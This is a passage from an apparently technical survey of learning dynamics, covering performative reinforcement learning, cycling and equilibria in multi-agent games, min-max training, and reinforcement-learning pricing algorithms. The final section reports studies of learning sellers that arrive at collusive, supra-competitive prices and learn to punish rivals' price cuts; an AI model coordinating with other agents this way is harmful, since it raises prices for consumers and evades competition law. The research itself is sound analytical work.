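The even mix is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, yet Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the learner's policy does not converge. They assume that the learner explores forever, uses the same step size for all actions, and gradually shifts towards greedy choice, and that random rewards keep its estimates from being exactly equal. Differences between the estimates tend to grow near the even mix, so the proof resembles the earlier argument about unstable rest points.

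Bell and colleagues have only a conjecture for loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent uses the learner's own action probabilities, and a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that always played rock would draw every game, but paper would beat the opponent's rock, so always playing rock is not ratifiable. The same reasoning rules out always playing paper or scissors. The only ratifiable policy is to play each action with equal probability, which is also the worst policy because it makes losses most frequent. In five runs with a temperature of 1/log n, the probability of rock kept oscillating.

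The eigenvalue test supports the conjecture. If the learner updates its three estimates at equal rates and holds the temperature at τ, the eigenvalues at the even mix have real part 1.5/τ − 1, so the mix is unstable for any τ below 1.5. The test does not prove the conjecture, because the temperature, and therefore the mean field, changes throughout the run.

Sometimes the share of time spent on each action converges even though the policy does not. Bell and colleagues prove that, in one-state problems with learners that become nearly deterministic, the actions with a positive long-run share must be equally good when each is always played. In the asymmetric Damascus problem, always staying earns 0 and always fleeing earns 5, so an epsilon-greedy learner with vanishing exploration can't settle into a fixed mix of the two. In rock-paper-scissors, five epsilon-greedy runs oscillated with longer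 and longer periods, and Bell and colleagues suspect that the shares don't converge either.

### Retraining after each response

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem from the developer's point of view. The developer deploys a policy, the environment changes in response, and the developer retrains in the new environment and deploys the result. Let V(π′; π) be the value of using policy π′ in the environment that π brings about. A policy π is performatively stable if no π′ has V(π′; π) > V(π; π), and performatively optimal if no π′ has V(π′; π′) > V(π; π).

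Performative stability is essentially ratifiability. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is stable, and a stable policy is ratifiable in every state it visits. Ratifiability is a notion of equilibrium for Bell and colleagues' model, although Mandal and colleagues write that the model leads to none because the environment's response is random. Both papers use Kakutani's theorem to prove existence.

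Mandal and colleagues show with a one-state example that a stable policy need not be optimal. Action a earns 1/2 − εθ and action b earns 1/2 + εθ, where θ is the probability of choosing a. Always choosing b is stable and earns 1/2, but choosing a with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8 on average, because it raises the reward of b.

Repeated retraining may not even find a stable policy. If a developer in Death in Damascus starts with a policy that usually stays, the best policy in the resulting environment is to flee, and after the next response it is to stay again. To prevent this, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared discounted visit counts, which favors spreading visits evenly. In Death in Damascus, retraining from p then gives

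new p = 1/2 − (10/λ)(p − 1/2),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 20, the deviation from 1/2 changes sign and halves each time. With λ = 5, it doubles until the developer is switching between the two deterministic policies. The policy gradient learner reaches 1/2 without a penalty, because it takes small steps and the environment responds after each one.

Mandal and colleagues' general theorem limits how strongly the environment may respond. If the visit counts change by some amount, the rewards may change by at most εᵣ times that amount, and the transition probabilities by at most εₚ times that amount. With S states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalized problem if

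λ > 12S^(3/2)(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − γ)⁴.

This condition can be very demanding. With two states, γ = 0.9 and εᵣ = εₚ = 0.01, λ must exceed about 41,000. If rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so a penalty this large would make the rewards almost irrelevant.

In practice, retraining can converge with much smaller penalties. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves and responded to its policy through a softmax rule. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the response was very sharp (an inverse temperature of 200). At an inverse temperature of 10, it converged only if λ was large enough.

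*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models delayed responses by making the environment in each round depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. The influence of past environments fades, so if one policy stays in place, the environment converges to a limit that depends only on that policy. Basu and colleagues describe a bank whose approval policy gradually shifts applicants' average credit score, which fits this pattern.

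One remedy is to keep each policy in place for several rounds before retraining, so that the environment has time to settle, as in two-timescale learning. Rank and colleagues also propose a method that trains on the data from all these rounds instead of only the last. In their simulations, it converged faster than the alternatives and found better solutions.

In Death in Damascus, delay is less of a problem for a learner that takes small steps. Suppose Death's estimate z of p follows dz/dt = r(p − z). Near p = 1/2, the joint system has trace −r and determinant 1.25r, so it is stable at any speed r. If r is below 5, the policy overshoots, but the swings die out.

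### Reaching the optimum

Basu and colleagues split the shortfall of a policy π from the optimal policy π⋆ into two parts:

V(π⋆; π⋆) − V(π; π) = [V(π⋆; π⋆) − V(π⋆; π)] + [V(π⋆; π) − V(π; π)].

In Newcomb's problem, with π always two-boxing, this equals (10 − 0) + (0 − 5) = 5. The first bracket is the gain from the predictor's response. Retraining depends only on the second bracket, which is a loss of 5 from switching to one-boxing.

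Their algorithm estimates the full gradient, which requires a model of how the rewards and transitions change with the policy. In experiments, it obtained more reward than methods that look for stable policies. However, its guarantee is loose. In the case they work out fully, it allows a shortfall of about 1/(1 − γ), which is half the range of possible values if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, deploy slightly altered policies in pairs and compare their values, which avoids modeling the environment's response. In Newcomb's problem, p = 0.51 earns 7.55 and p = 0.49 earns 7.45, so the estimated slope is 0.10/0.02 = 5, which has the correct sign. The method averages such estimates over many random directions, takes a small step in the direction of increasing value, and repeats.

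They prove that it gets within any chosen error e of the performative optimum if the objective includes an entropy bonus that is large enough relative to the environment's response, the response is smooth, and every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The bonus slightly changes the optimum. In Newcomb's problem with a bonus weight of 1, for example, the optimum is to one-box 99.3% of the time.

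The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/e⁴, so halving the error e takes about 16 times as many. This may be feasible in a simulation. With real drivers, each evaluation would require deploying a policy and waiting for people to adjust, and the comparison would fail if an earlier trial had irreversibly changed their behavior.

### Stable mixtures of policies

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) determines how much of the theory still holds if the environment can respond in any way, even discontinuously. For example, suppose the learner stays in Damascus with probability p and otherwise flees to another city. Death goes to whichever city the learner is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if there is a tie. No policy is then ratifiable, because fleeing is better if p is at least 1/2 and staying is better if p is below 1/2.

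Mandal's solution is a mixture that draws a policy at random at the start of each episode. The environment responds to the policy drawn, not to the mixture as a whole. A mixture of policies with p just above and just below 1/2 can send Death to each city half the time. This mixture earns about 5, and no fixed policy would do noticeably better in those environments. But drawing "always stay" or "always flee" with equal probability earns 0, because Death responds to each draw.

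The global stability gap of a mixture is the most that a single alternative policy π′ could gain on average:

global gap = max over π′ of (average of V(π′; π) − V(π; π)),

where the average is over the policies π in the mixture. The local gap instead counts the gains in each state according to how often π visits it, so it ignores how π′ would change the states the learner reaches. Neither gap credits π′ with changing the environment's response. Always two-boxing in Newcomb's problem therefore has a gap of zero on both measures.

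Mandal proves that the local gap can always be made small. After each deployment, the algorithm multiplies the probability of action a in state s by exp(η w(s) Q(s, a)) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here η is a step size, w(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in s, and Q is its Q-function in the current environment. After T rounds, the equal mixture of all deployed policies has a local gap of at most

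√(S ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions. With two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 1 after about 7,000 rounds and below 0.1 after about 700,000.

No algorithm can always make the global gap small. Mandal's counterexample is a chain of stages, each offering the same two actions. One action is safe at every stage, and the other can end the episode without a reward. The environment chooses which action is safe so as to minimize the deployed policy's chance of surviving all the stages. If there are ten stages and the unsafe action ends the episode half the time, a learner that chooses each action with equal probability survives with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

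If each action is safe half the time, changing the choice at a single stage gains nothing on average, so the local gap is zero. But a learner that always chooses the first action survives every time in one environment and 0.1% of the time in the other, about 50% on average. Mandal proves that every mixture in this problem has a global gap above a fixed positive number.

If the transition probabilities stay within a distance εₚ of some fixed reference, a version of the algorithm without the weights w(s) reduces the global gap to at most γεₚ/(1 − γ)³, however abruptly the probabilities change within that range. With γ = 0.9 and εₚ = 0.01, the bound is 9, but values only range from 0 to 10, so the guarantee is useful only when the transitions barely depend on the policy.

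Mandal also proves a lower bound of γεₚ/(8(1 − γ)) for learners that see only sampled trajectories, and describes it as unavoidable. The theorem applies only to learners that have seen at most K/(24εₚ²) trajectories, where K is the number of actions. For 20 actions and εₚ = 0.1, that is 83 trajectories. The chain example gives a lower bound that holds for every mixture, however long training lasts, but this bound is proportional to εₚ², so it is much smaller than the sampled-trajectory bound when εₚ is small.

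*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) extends performative stability to several learners, where each learner's environment also includes the other learners.

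## Several learners at once

When two programs learn by playing against each other, each is part of the other's environment. Their combined updates still form a single noisy recursion whose parameters are both players' policies, so the limit-set theorem applies as before. But there is usually no single quantity that both updates improve.

For a lone policy gradient learner, the expected reward J serves as a Lyapunov function. With two learners, the first learner's updates raise its reward J₁, but the second learner's updates may lower it. This problem disappears if both learners receive the same reward, because each update then raises it. A potential game is one in which a single function captures every player's incentives in this way. In other games, the joint ODE can cycle forever or behave chaotically, even with only two players.

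### Circling an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may randomize.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time.

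The replicator dynamic is a standard model of learning in games. If a player chooses action a with probability xₐ, and a currently earns uₐ on average, then

dxₐ/dt = xₐ(uₐ − average payoff of the player's current policy).

Under the replicator equation, actions that earn more than the player's average payoff become more common. A softmax learner follows this equation if each action's logit rises at a rate equal to the action's payoff. With two actions, policy gradient moves each player's policy in the same direction, but the rate has an extra factor of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the actions. This factor slows learning near deterministic policies.

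Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. In matching pennies, the replicator dynamic is

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1), dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

Along every solution, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. A pair that starts at (0.9, 0.5) therefore moves through (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), returns to (0.9, 0.5), and repeats the loop forever. Policy gradient also produces closed loops, because it keeps 1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)) constant.

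Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove a general version for two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. Almost every solution returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds for a broad family of learning rules, and the players may use different ones.

The proof tracks the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs. An action's payoff depends on the opponent's policy but not on the player's own, so none of these differences directly affects its own rate of change. The trace of the joint system's Jacobian is therefore zero, and the flow preserves volume, so a region of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. In these games, a conserved quantity also keeps the differences bounded, and Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that almost every solution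 returns arbitrarily close to its starting point.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the probabilities of some actions approach zero and play keeps moving among the rest. Play converges from every starting point only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is deterministic.

A player can do well by common measures of success while its policy keeps cycling. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, by using the best fixed policy in hindsight. In matching pennies, a player that starts with an even mix has a regret of at most 0.69/t after time t, whatever its opponent does. The average policy over each loop also equals the equilibrium. Yet whenever player 1 chooses heads 90% of the time, an opponent that always chose tails would win an average of 0.8 per round.

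### Chain-recurrent sets as the outcome of a game

If learners often fail to reach Nash equilibria, perhaps game theory should predict something else. Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2018 and 2019 that a game's outcome should be whatever learning leads to, and that chain-recurrent sets are the right way to describe it. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) explains the idea. Two chain-recurrent points belong to the same component if chains with arbitrarily small jumps lead from each to the other. The predicted outcomes are the sink components, which such chains cannot leave. A computer that rounds its numbers cannot distinguish a true solution from a chain with tiny jumps, so a finer prediction would be hard to justify.

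A theorem by Charles Conley partly replaces the missing Lyapunov function. For any continuous flow on a compact space, some function decreases along every solution outside the chain-recurrent set and is constant on each component of that set. But the chain-recurrent set can be very large. In matching pennies, small jumps can carry the players from one loop to the next, so every pair of policies is chain recurrent and Conley's function is constant everywhere. The prediction that the learners approach the chain-recurrent set is then correct but rules out no pair of policies.

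### A game whose equilibria form a ring

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove that no learning rule for the following game has chain-recurrent points that are exactly the Nash equilibria. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Center | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
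| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six pairs of actions are equilibria: Top–Left, Top–Right, Center–Right, Center–Middle, Bottom–Middle and Bottom–Left. Each pair differs from the next in only one player's action, and that player earns the same either way. All mixtures of two neighboring pairs are also equilibria. The last pair connects to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a ring in the four-dimensional space of policies.

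No continuous flow can have this ring as its whole chain-recurrent set. If one did, the ring would attract the entire space uniformly, and the flow would have to shrink a solid region without holes onto the ring. This is impossible without tearing the region, just as no continuous flow can push every point of a disk out to its rim. Milionis and colleagues make the argument rigorous with the Conley index, a topological measure that has different values for a ring and a solid region.

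They describe the result informally as showing that no dynamics converge to Nash equilibria in every game. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this depends on a strong definition of convergence. Play does reach an equilibrium from every start under a simple rule of moving straight towards one chosen equilibrium, say Top–Left, and stopping at any equilibrium on the way.

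The problem with this rule is that some of its chain recurrent policies are not equilibria. Every point on the ring is a rest point, so small jumps can carry the players around it from Top–Left to Center–Middle. One more small jump takes them off the ring, and the rule then moves them straight back to Top–Left through policies that are not equilibria. Noise could in principle drive learners around this loop repeatedly.

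The ring exists only because of exact ties between payoffs, and almost all games lack such ties. For games without them, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets their strong definition. Under this rule, play moves straight towards one equilibrium at a speed proportional to the players' total shortfall from their best replies.

The obstacle can return when the goal is only an approximate equilibrium. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its policy. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria of this game still surround a hole for ε up to about 0.09. The hole remains after small changes to the payoffs, so for a fixed ε such as 0.03, the impossibility holds for every game close enough to this one. All these results concern deterministic rules without memory, which include the ODEs of the learners considered here.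 Some randomized rules converge to approximate equilibria.

### Brittleness and Morse decompositions

Milionis and colleagues use chain recurrence to prove their theorem but doubt that it is the right tool for describing games. Models of learning are only approximate, and a tiny change in the dynamics can drastically change the chain-recurrent set. Without an entropy bonus, every point in matching pennies is chain recurrent. Adding a bonus for both players, however small, turns the closed loops into inward spirals and leaves the equilibrium as the only chain-recurrent point at which both players randomize.

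One proposed alternative is a Morse decomposition, which is a finite, ordered collection of separate invariant sets. Every solution outside these sets runs from one to another lower in the order. Each set must be isolated, meaning it contains every solution that stays in some neighborhood of it for all past and future time. Small changes in the dynamics may therefore change what happens inside these neighborhoods, but they cannot create new long-run behavior elsewhere.

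A robust Morse decomposition can lose detail. In matching pennies, treating the square of all policies as a single Morse set gives a valid decomposition with or without the entropy bonus. This decomposition is robust, but it doesn't distinguish learners that circle forever from learners that settle.

### Sink equilibria

Chain-recurrent sets are also hard to compute, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested an approximation based on a game's response graph (also called its preference graph). Each node in the graph is a combination of the players' actions, called a profile. An arrow connects two profiles if they differ only in one player's action, and it points to the profile that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of profiles that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leaving the group.

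In the coordination problem, if the two players learn separately, each matching profile is a sink equilibrium on its own. In matching pennies, the arrows form a cycle through all four profiles, so the whole graph is one sink equilibrium. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find all sink equilibria in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. It also gives an algorithm for the probability that noisy learners end in each one, given their starting profile. But payoff tables grow exponentially with the number of players, and finding sink equilibria from some more compact descriptions is intractable.

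Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. They conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria correspond one to one, which would have made the long-run outcomes easy to compute. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) refuted the conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*.

Part of their three-player counterexample is a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if the sum is odd and nothing otherwise. No path of arrows leads from "all choose 0" to "all choose 1", because after one player switches to 1, nobody gains by switching again. But if all three choose 1 with the same probability w, the replicator dynamic gives

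dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The drift is positive between 0 and 1 except at w = 1/2, where it is zero. A solution that starts near 0 approaches 1/2, and a small jump past that point reaches another solution that leads to 1. Any attractor that contains the first profile must therefore contain the last. In the full game, extra actions place the two profiles in different sink equilibria, so a single attractor contains both. The conjecture also fails with two players, but the route between the sinks is longer.

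Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition under which the graph does determine the attractors of a two-player game. It covers every choice of two actions per player for which exactly three of the four resulting profiles are in the sink equilibrium. At the profile diagonally opposite the missing one, the players' gains from each switching alone to their other action must not add up to a positive number. If the condition holds, the sink equilibrium defines an attractor, made up of all the mixed policies whose possible outcomes lie within it. The condition is easy to check, and zero-sum games meet it. For games that do not meet it, nobody yet has an efficient method of finding the attractors.

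### Cycles that attract

Matching pennies has infinitely many loops, none of which attracts nearby trajectories, but other games have a single cycle that does. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a game with three actions per player in which learning leads away from the only equilibrium and towards a cycle of six profiles. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives an efficient test for such cycles.

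The stability test starts from best-response dynamics, in which each player always uses the action with the highest accumulated payoff. Between two switches of action, payoffs accumulate at constant rates, so a matrix maps their values at one switch to their values at the next. Multiplying the matrices for all switches in a proposed cycle gives the effect of one lap. Apart from borderline cases, the cycle is stable if this product has a real eigenvalue that is above 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if the corresponding eigenvector describes payoffs that produce this sequence of switches. A cycle is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, so the test covers both. If a sink equilibrium is a cycle, it is an attractor of the replicator dynamic.

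In Shapley's game with payoffs of 0 and 1, a calculation gives an eigenvalue of about 9.9, so each lap takes almost ten times as long as the last. Each visit to a profile lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The learners' policies therefore stay nearly fixed for longer and longer periods, and a developer who watched only one of these periods would conclude that the learners had converged.

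The cycle is not necessarily worse than the equilibrium. At the equilibrium of Shapley's game, the players earn a total of 2/3 per round. On the cycle, one player earns 1 and the other 0 in each round, for a total of 1.

### Why a universal learning rule may not exist

For games without ties, the obstacle to reaching equilibrium may be computational rather than topological. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. Learners might still reach an equilibrium through steps that each take little computation, but they could need exponentially many.

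Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no deterministic rule with efficiently computable steps converges to an equilibrium in every game, unless all of PPAD is efficiently solvable. The rule that moves straight towards an equilibrium is not a counterexample, because computing even one of its steps is as hard as finding the equilibrium. One step gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show how to find an equilibrium efficiently on a known line.

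They also prove that if a rule and its Lyapunov function were both efficient to compute for every game, PPAD would equal a class that researchers believe to be smaller. So the measure of progress that a single objective automatically provides probably has no efficiently computable substitute that works in every game.

The general conjecture remains open. Biggar and colleagues show that a common style of proof, which treats the learning rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle it. If a prover can query the rule's steps at only a limited number of points, an adversary can give answers that are consistent with a convergent rule but provide no information about the equilibria. Learners can still reach equilibrium in some games, such as potential games.

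### Training that settles on the wrong set

Adversarial training is often a min-max problem, in which one learner adjusts x to lower an objective Φ(x, y) and another adjusts y to raise it. A critical point is a pair (x, y) at which both gradients are zero. In ordinary minimization, under suitable conditions, noisy gradient descent converges to critical points and avoids saddles, so its likely end states are local minima.

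Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, show that this reasoning does not extend to min-max problems. They prove that a wide range of training methods with shrinking steps, including several designed to stop cycling, all follow the same ODE. Under suitable conditions, the earlier results about limit sets, attractors and unstable points therefore apply to these methods, but an attractor need not contain a critical point.

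One of their examples is

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), which gives dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³).

With ε = 0, the solutions are circles around the only critical point, at zero. For a small positive ε, the extra term changes half the squared distance from zero at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, this rate is positive if r² < 4/3 and negative if r² > 4/3. So every solution that doesn't start at zero approaches a loop of radius about 1.15. With ε = 0.01, moving from radius 0.1 to radius 1 takes about 600 units of time, or nearly 100 laps.

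The extra-gradient method, which evaluates the gradient one step ahead before each update, spirals inward when ε = 0. Near zero, it shrinks the distance from zero at a rate of about α/2, where α is the step size, while the extra term increases that distance at a rate of ε/2. The method therefore spirals inward only while α is larger than about ε. Once α falls below that, it ends up on the same loop as the other methods.

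Another example has a good, stable solution near x = 0.08 and y = 0.4. An unstable loop surrounds it, and an attracting loop surrounds the unstable one. Training that starts outside the inner loop is likely to end on the outer loop instead of reaching the solution. Averaging the parameters over a run does not help, because the average can settle at a point that isn't critical. Hsieh and colleagues consider it an open question whether loops like these occur in large-scale training.

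### Judging adversarial training and self-play

In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself. In adversarial training for safety, an attacker may look for inputs that make a model misbehave while the model learns to resist them. Developers of such systems usually hope for an equilibrium in which no attack works well. The examples above show that steady average scores, low regret and long periods without change can all occur in training that never reaches such an equilibrium.

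A more direct test is to freeze one learner and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent does much better than the current one, the pair is not at equilibrium. In matching pennies, this test would reveal the loss of 0.8 per round at p = 0.9 even though the player's average policy is perfect. Failing to find a stronger opponent is weaker evidence that the pair is at equilibrium, because the new opponent may have trained badly. Testing a model against saved attackers from earlier in training can also reveal cycling, since training against newer attacks may have reduced its resistance to old ones.

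In two-player zero-sum games, a developer can sometimes use the average by saving many policies and drawing one at random for each game. This protects against an opponent that cannot tell which policy was drawn. It is less useful when an attacker can query one deployed model repeatedly, and it has no comparable guarantee outside zero-sum games. Markets with competing pricing algorithms, for example, are generally not zero-sum, because all sellers can gain from higher prices.

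## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Two sellers can both earn more if neither undercuts the other. Competition law generally forbids such an agreement, but two learning programs may arrive at high prices without one. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) define algorithmic collusion as prices above the competitive level that emerge as learning agents interact repeatedly. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, use a stricter definition, which also requires sellers to respond to a rival's price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

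Many legal scholars see a gap here, because antitrust law targets agreements between competitors. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that the law can still cover such cases, since the reasons for tolerating tacit coordination between human managers don't apply to algorithms.

The first evidence came from simulations. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak reported that Q-learners with no memory of past play could sustain collusion. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learners that remember past prices can learn to punish a rival for cutting its price. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) then studied firms that choose quantities and see only a noisy market price. Real markets also provide indirect evidence. In German gasoline retail, profit margins rose by 28% after a critical mass of firms adopted pricing algorithms.

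### Firms that share a memory

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms produce x₁ and x₂ at no cost, and the price is 1 − x₁ − x₂ on average. Firm 1's best reply to x₂ is (1 − x₂)/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If each produced 1/4 instead, each would earn 1/8, but either firm could raise its profit to 9/64 by producing 3/8.

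Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studies actor-critic learners that play such a game repeatedly. Both firms observe the same state s, which summarizes past prices, and each firm's policy ρ assigns an output to every state. The actor's update is

ρ(s) ← ρ(s) + α (best output in s − ρ(s) + noise),

where the critic estimates the best output and the noise is deliberate exploration. The critic aims at the value of each output if the rival kept its current policy forever. This is wrong while both firms are learning, but it becomes less wrong as the steps shrink.

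If the critic's errors fade fast enough, the two policies follow the ODE

dρ/dt = B(ρ) − ρ,

where B(ρ) contains each firm's best policy against the other's current one. Where several policies are equally good, the ODE becomes a differential inclusion. The need for an accurate critic resembles the two-timescale theorem's requirement that the critic be fast relative to the actor. Possnig assumes this accuracy, although a changing rival makes it hard to achieve. The results do survive a small, smooth bias in the critic, in which case the firms end up near an equilibrium instead of exactly at one.

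The rest points of the ODE are the equilibria of the repeated game in which each firm's output depends only on s. Possnig's two theorems apply the eigenvalue test to the equilibria near which best replies are unique and smooth. The learners converge with positive probability to each stable equilibrium, because exploration noise can carry their policies into any basin of attraction. The noise can also push the policies in every direction, so the probability of converging to a linearly unstable equilibrium is zero. The theorems don't rule out that the policies cycle instead of converging.

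### Two ways to remember a price

The learners in this market converge to the competitive equilibrium if they have no memory. If they have memory, the outcome depends on how the state changes. Possnig compares two rules for updating a state that is either A or B. Under last-price memory, the state is A after a low price and B after a high one. Under direction-switching memory, a low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged.

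Suppose both firms produce 1/3 in both states, and the rival then produces slightly more in state A. If the firm ignored the future, it would produce a little less in A. But A has also become the less profitable state, so the firm gains by spending less time there.

With direction-switching memory, a low price ends state A, so the firm has a reason to produce more in A and push the price down. In B it has a reason to produce less, because a high price keeps the state at B. The rival has the same incentives, and if they are strong enough, output rises in A and falls in B until it differs greatly between the two states.

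When the firm remembers only the last price, a high price leads to state B from either state. The firm therefore cuts its output by the same amount in both states, which does not widen the gap between the two outputs. The ordinary best reply gradually closes that gap.

The eigenvalue condition makes this exact. Let b be the slope of the one-period best reply, u₂ the effect of the rival's output on the firm's profit, and u₁₁ the second derivative of profit with respect to the firm's own output. P(AB) and P(BA) are the probabilities of switching from A to B and from B to A, primes denote their derivatives with respect to output, and δ is the discount factor. The competitive equilibrium is unstable if

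|b + δ (P′(AB) + P′(BA)) u₂ / (ω u₁₁)| > 1, with ω = 1 − δ + δ(P(AB) + P(BA)).

Under last-price memory, P(AB) is the probability of a high price and P(BA) is the probability of a low price. They add up to 1, so their derivatives cancel and stability depends only on |b|. In the example, b = −1/2, so the competitive equilibrium is stable.

Under direction-switching memory, both switching probabilities equal the probability of a low price. In the example, u₂ = −1/3 and u₁₁ = −2. With δ = 0.98 and low prices half the time, the competitive equilibrium is unstable only if raising total output by 0.01 makes a low price at least 4.6 percentage points more likely. If low prices occur 10% of the time, about 1 percentage point is enough. When switches are rarer, each state lasts longer, so a difference in profit between the states matters more.

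Possnig shows that for a broad class of markets with patient firms, some direction-switching rule makes the competitive equilibrium unstable and also supports a collusive one. The second property matters because instability alone does not imply collusion. In the collusive state, firms restrict output because producing more would make a low price more likely, and a low price starts a punishment phase. During punishment, they produce a lot because cutting back would make a high price more likely, which would prolong the punishment. With last-price memory, the competitive equilibrium is the only symmetric equilibrium in these markets.

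Whether firms can learn the collusive equilibrium depends on its own eigenvalues, and Possnig gives a separate condition that is sufficient for learning to be possible. If the best equilibrium of this kind meets that condition, the learners have a positive probability of earning almost as much as fully rational firms, restricted to a fine grid of outputs, would earn in their best symmetric equilibrium.

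### Checking the forecast

In an online appendix, Possnig (2024) tested the theory on a market with outputs between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.98 and a best-reply slope of −0.39. The direction-switching rule was slightly more general, with a band of prices that triggered a switch in each state. The step size at period t was t^(−0.6). An experiment consisted of 960 runs, each lasting a million periods, or about 630 units of ODE time. Runs started either anywhere in the policy space or within about 1% of the competitive equilibrium.

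| Memory | Starting region | Ended near the competitive equilibrium | Ended near the best collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last price | Anywhere | All | None |
| Last price | Near competitive | All | None |
| Direction-switching | Anywhere | None | 99.8% |
| Direction-switching | Near competitive | None | 98.1% |

The eigenvalues predicted the pattern in the third column before any runs, but not the percentages in the last column, because the theorems only show whether an outcome has zero or positive probability. In the third experiment, the other 0.2% of runs (about two) ended near another stable equilibrium, with outputs of about 0.30 in both states.

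Possnig (2023), an earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, found the same pattern in a market with a best-reply slope of −0.5 and a memory term of 2.28. Their sum is 1.78, so under the ODE a small gap between the two states' outputs grows like e^(0.78t). In 96 runs of 25,000 periods that started near the competitive output of 1.58, learners with last-price memory stayed there, while those with direction-switching memory all left, and most ended near one of two collusive equilibria. In one, the firms produce 1.52 in state A and 1.94 in state B, and in the other these outputs are reversed. The runs split about evenly between the two, so noise determined which state became the punishment.

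These simulations test only whether noisy policy updates follow the ODE, because Possnig replaced the critic's estimates with exact best replies. They don't show whether a critic could learn accurate values in such a market. Possnig also constructed both examples to have an unstable competitive equilibrium. Replicating the 2024 runs exactly would require knowing the noise variance, which the appendix gives as both 0.1 and 0.25.

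*Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) uses the same approach to derive necessary and sufficient conditions for learning Nash equilibria in a repeated Bertrand game, where firms set prices.

### High prices that cannot last

A pricing algorithm without memory can't punish a rival for undercutting it, yet such algorithms often charge high prices in simulations. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) explains why and proves that these prices eventually collapse.

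In a simple example, two Q-learners sell the same product and can charge 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1. They have no state variable, so each keeps one Q-value per price. In each round the cheaper seller sells one unit, which costs nothing to produce, and equal prices split the sale. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 0.2. If both charge 1, each earns 0.5 per round, and with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, each seller's Q-value for that price settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. As long as all their other Q-values are below 5 and neither seller explores, both charge 1 forever. The same can happen at any common price.

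Exploration disrupts this pattern. A seller that tries 0.9 while its rival charges 1 sells the whole unit, and its update target is 0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4. After enough such trials, its entry for 0.9 exceeds 5 and it switches to that price. The rival now sells nothing at 1, so its entry for that price falls until it prefers a different one, and a series of undercuts can follow.

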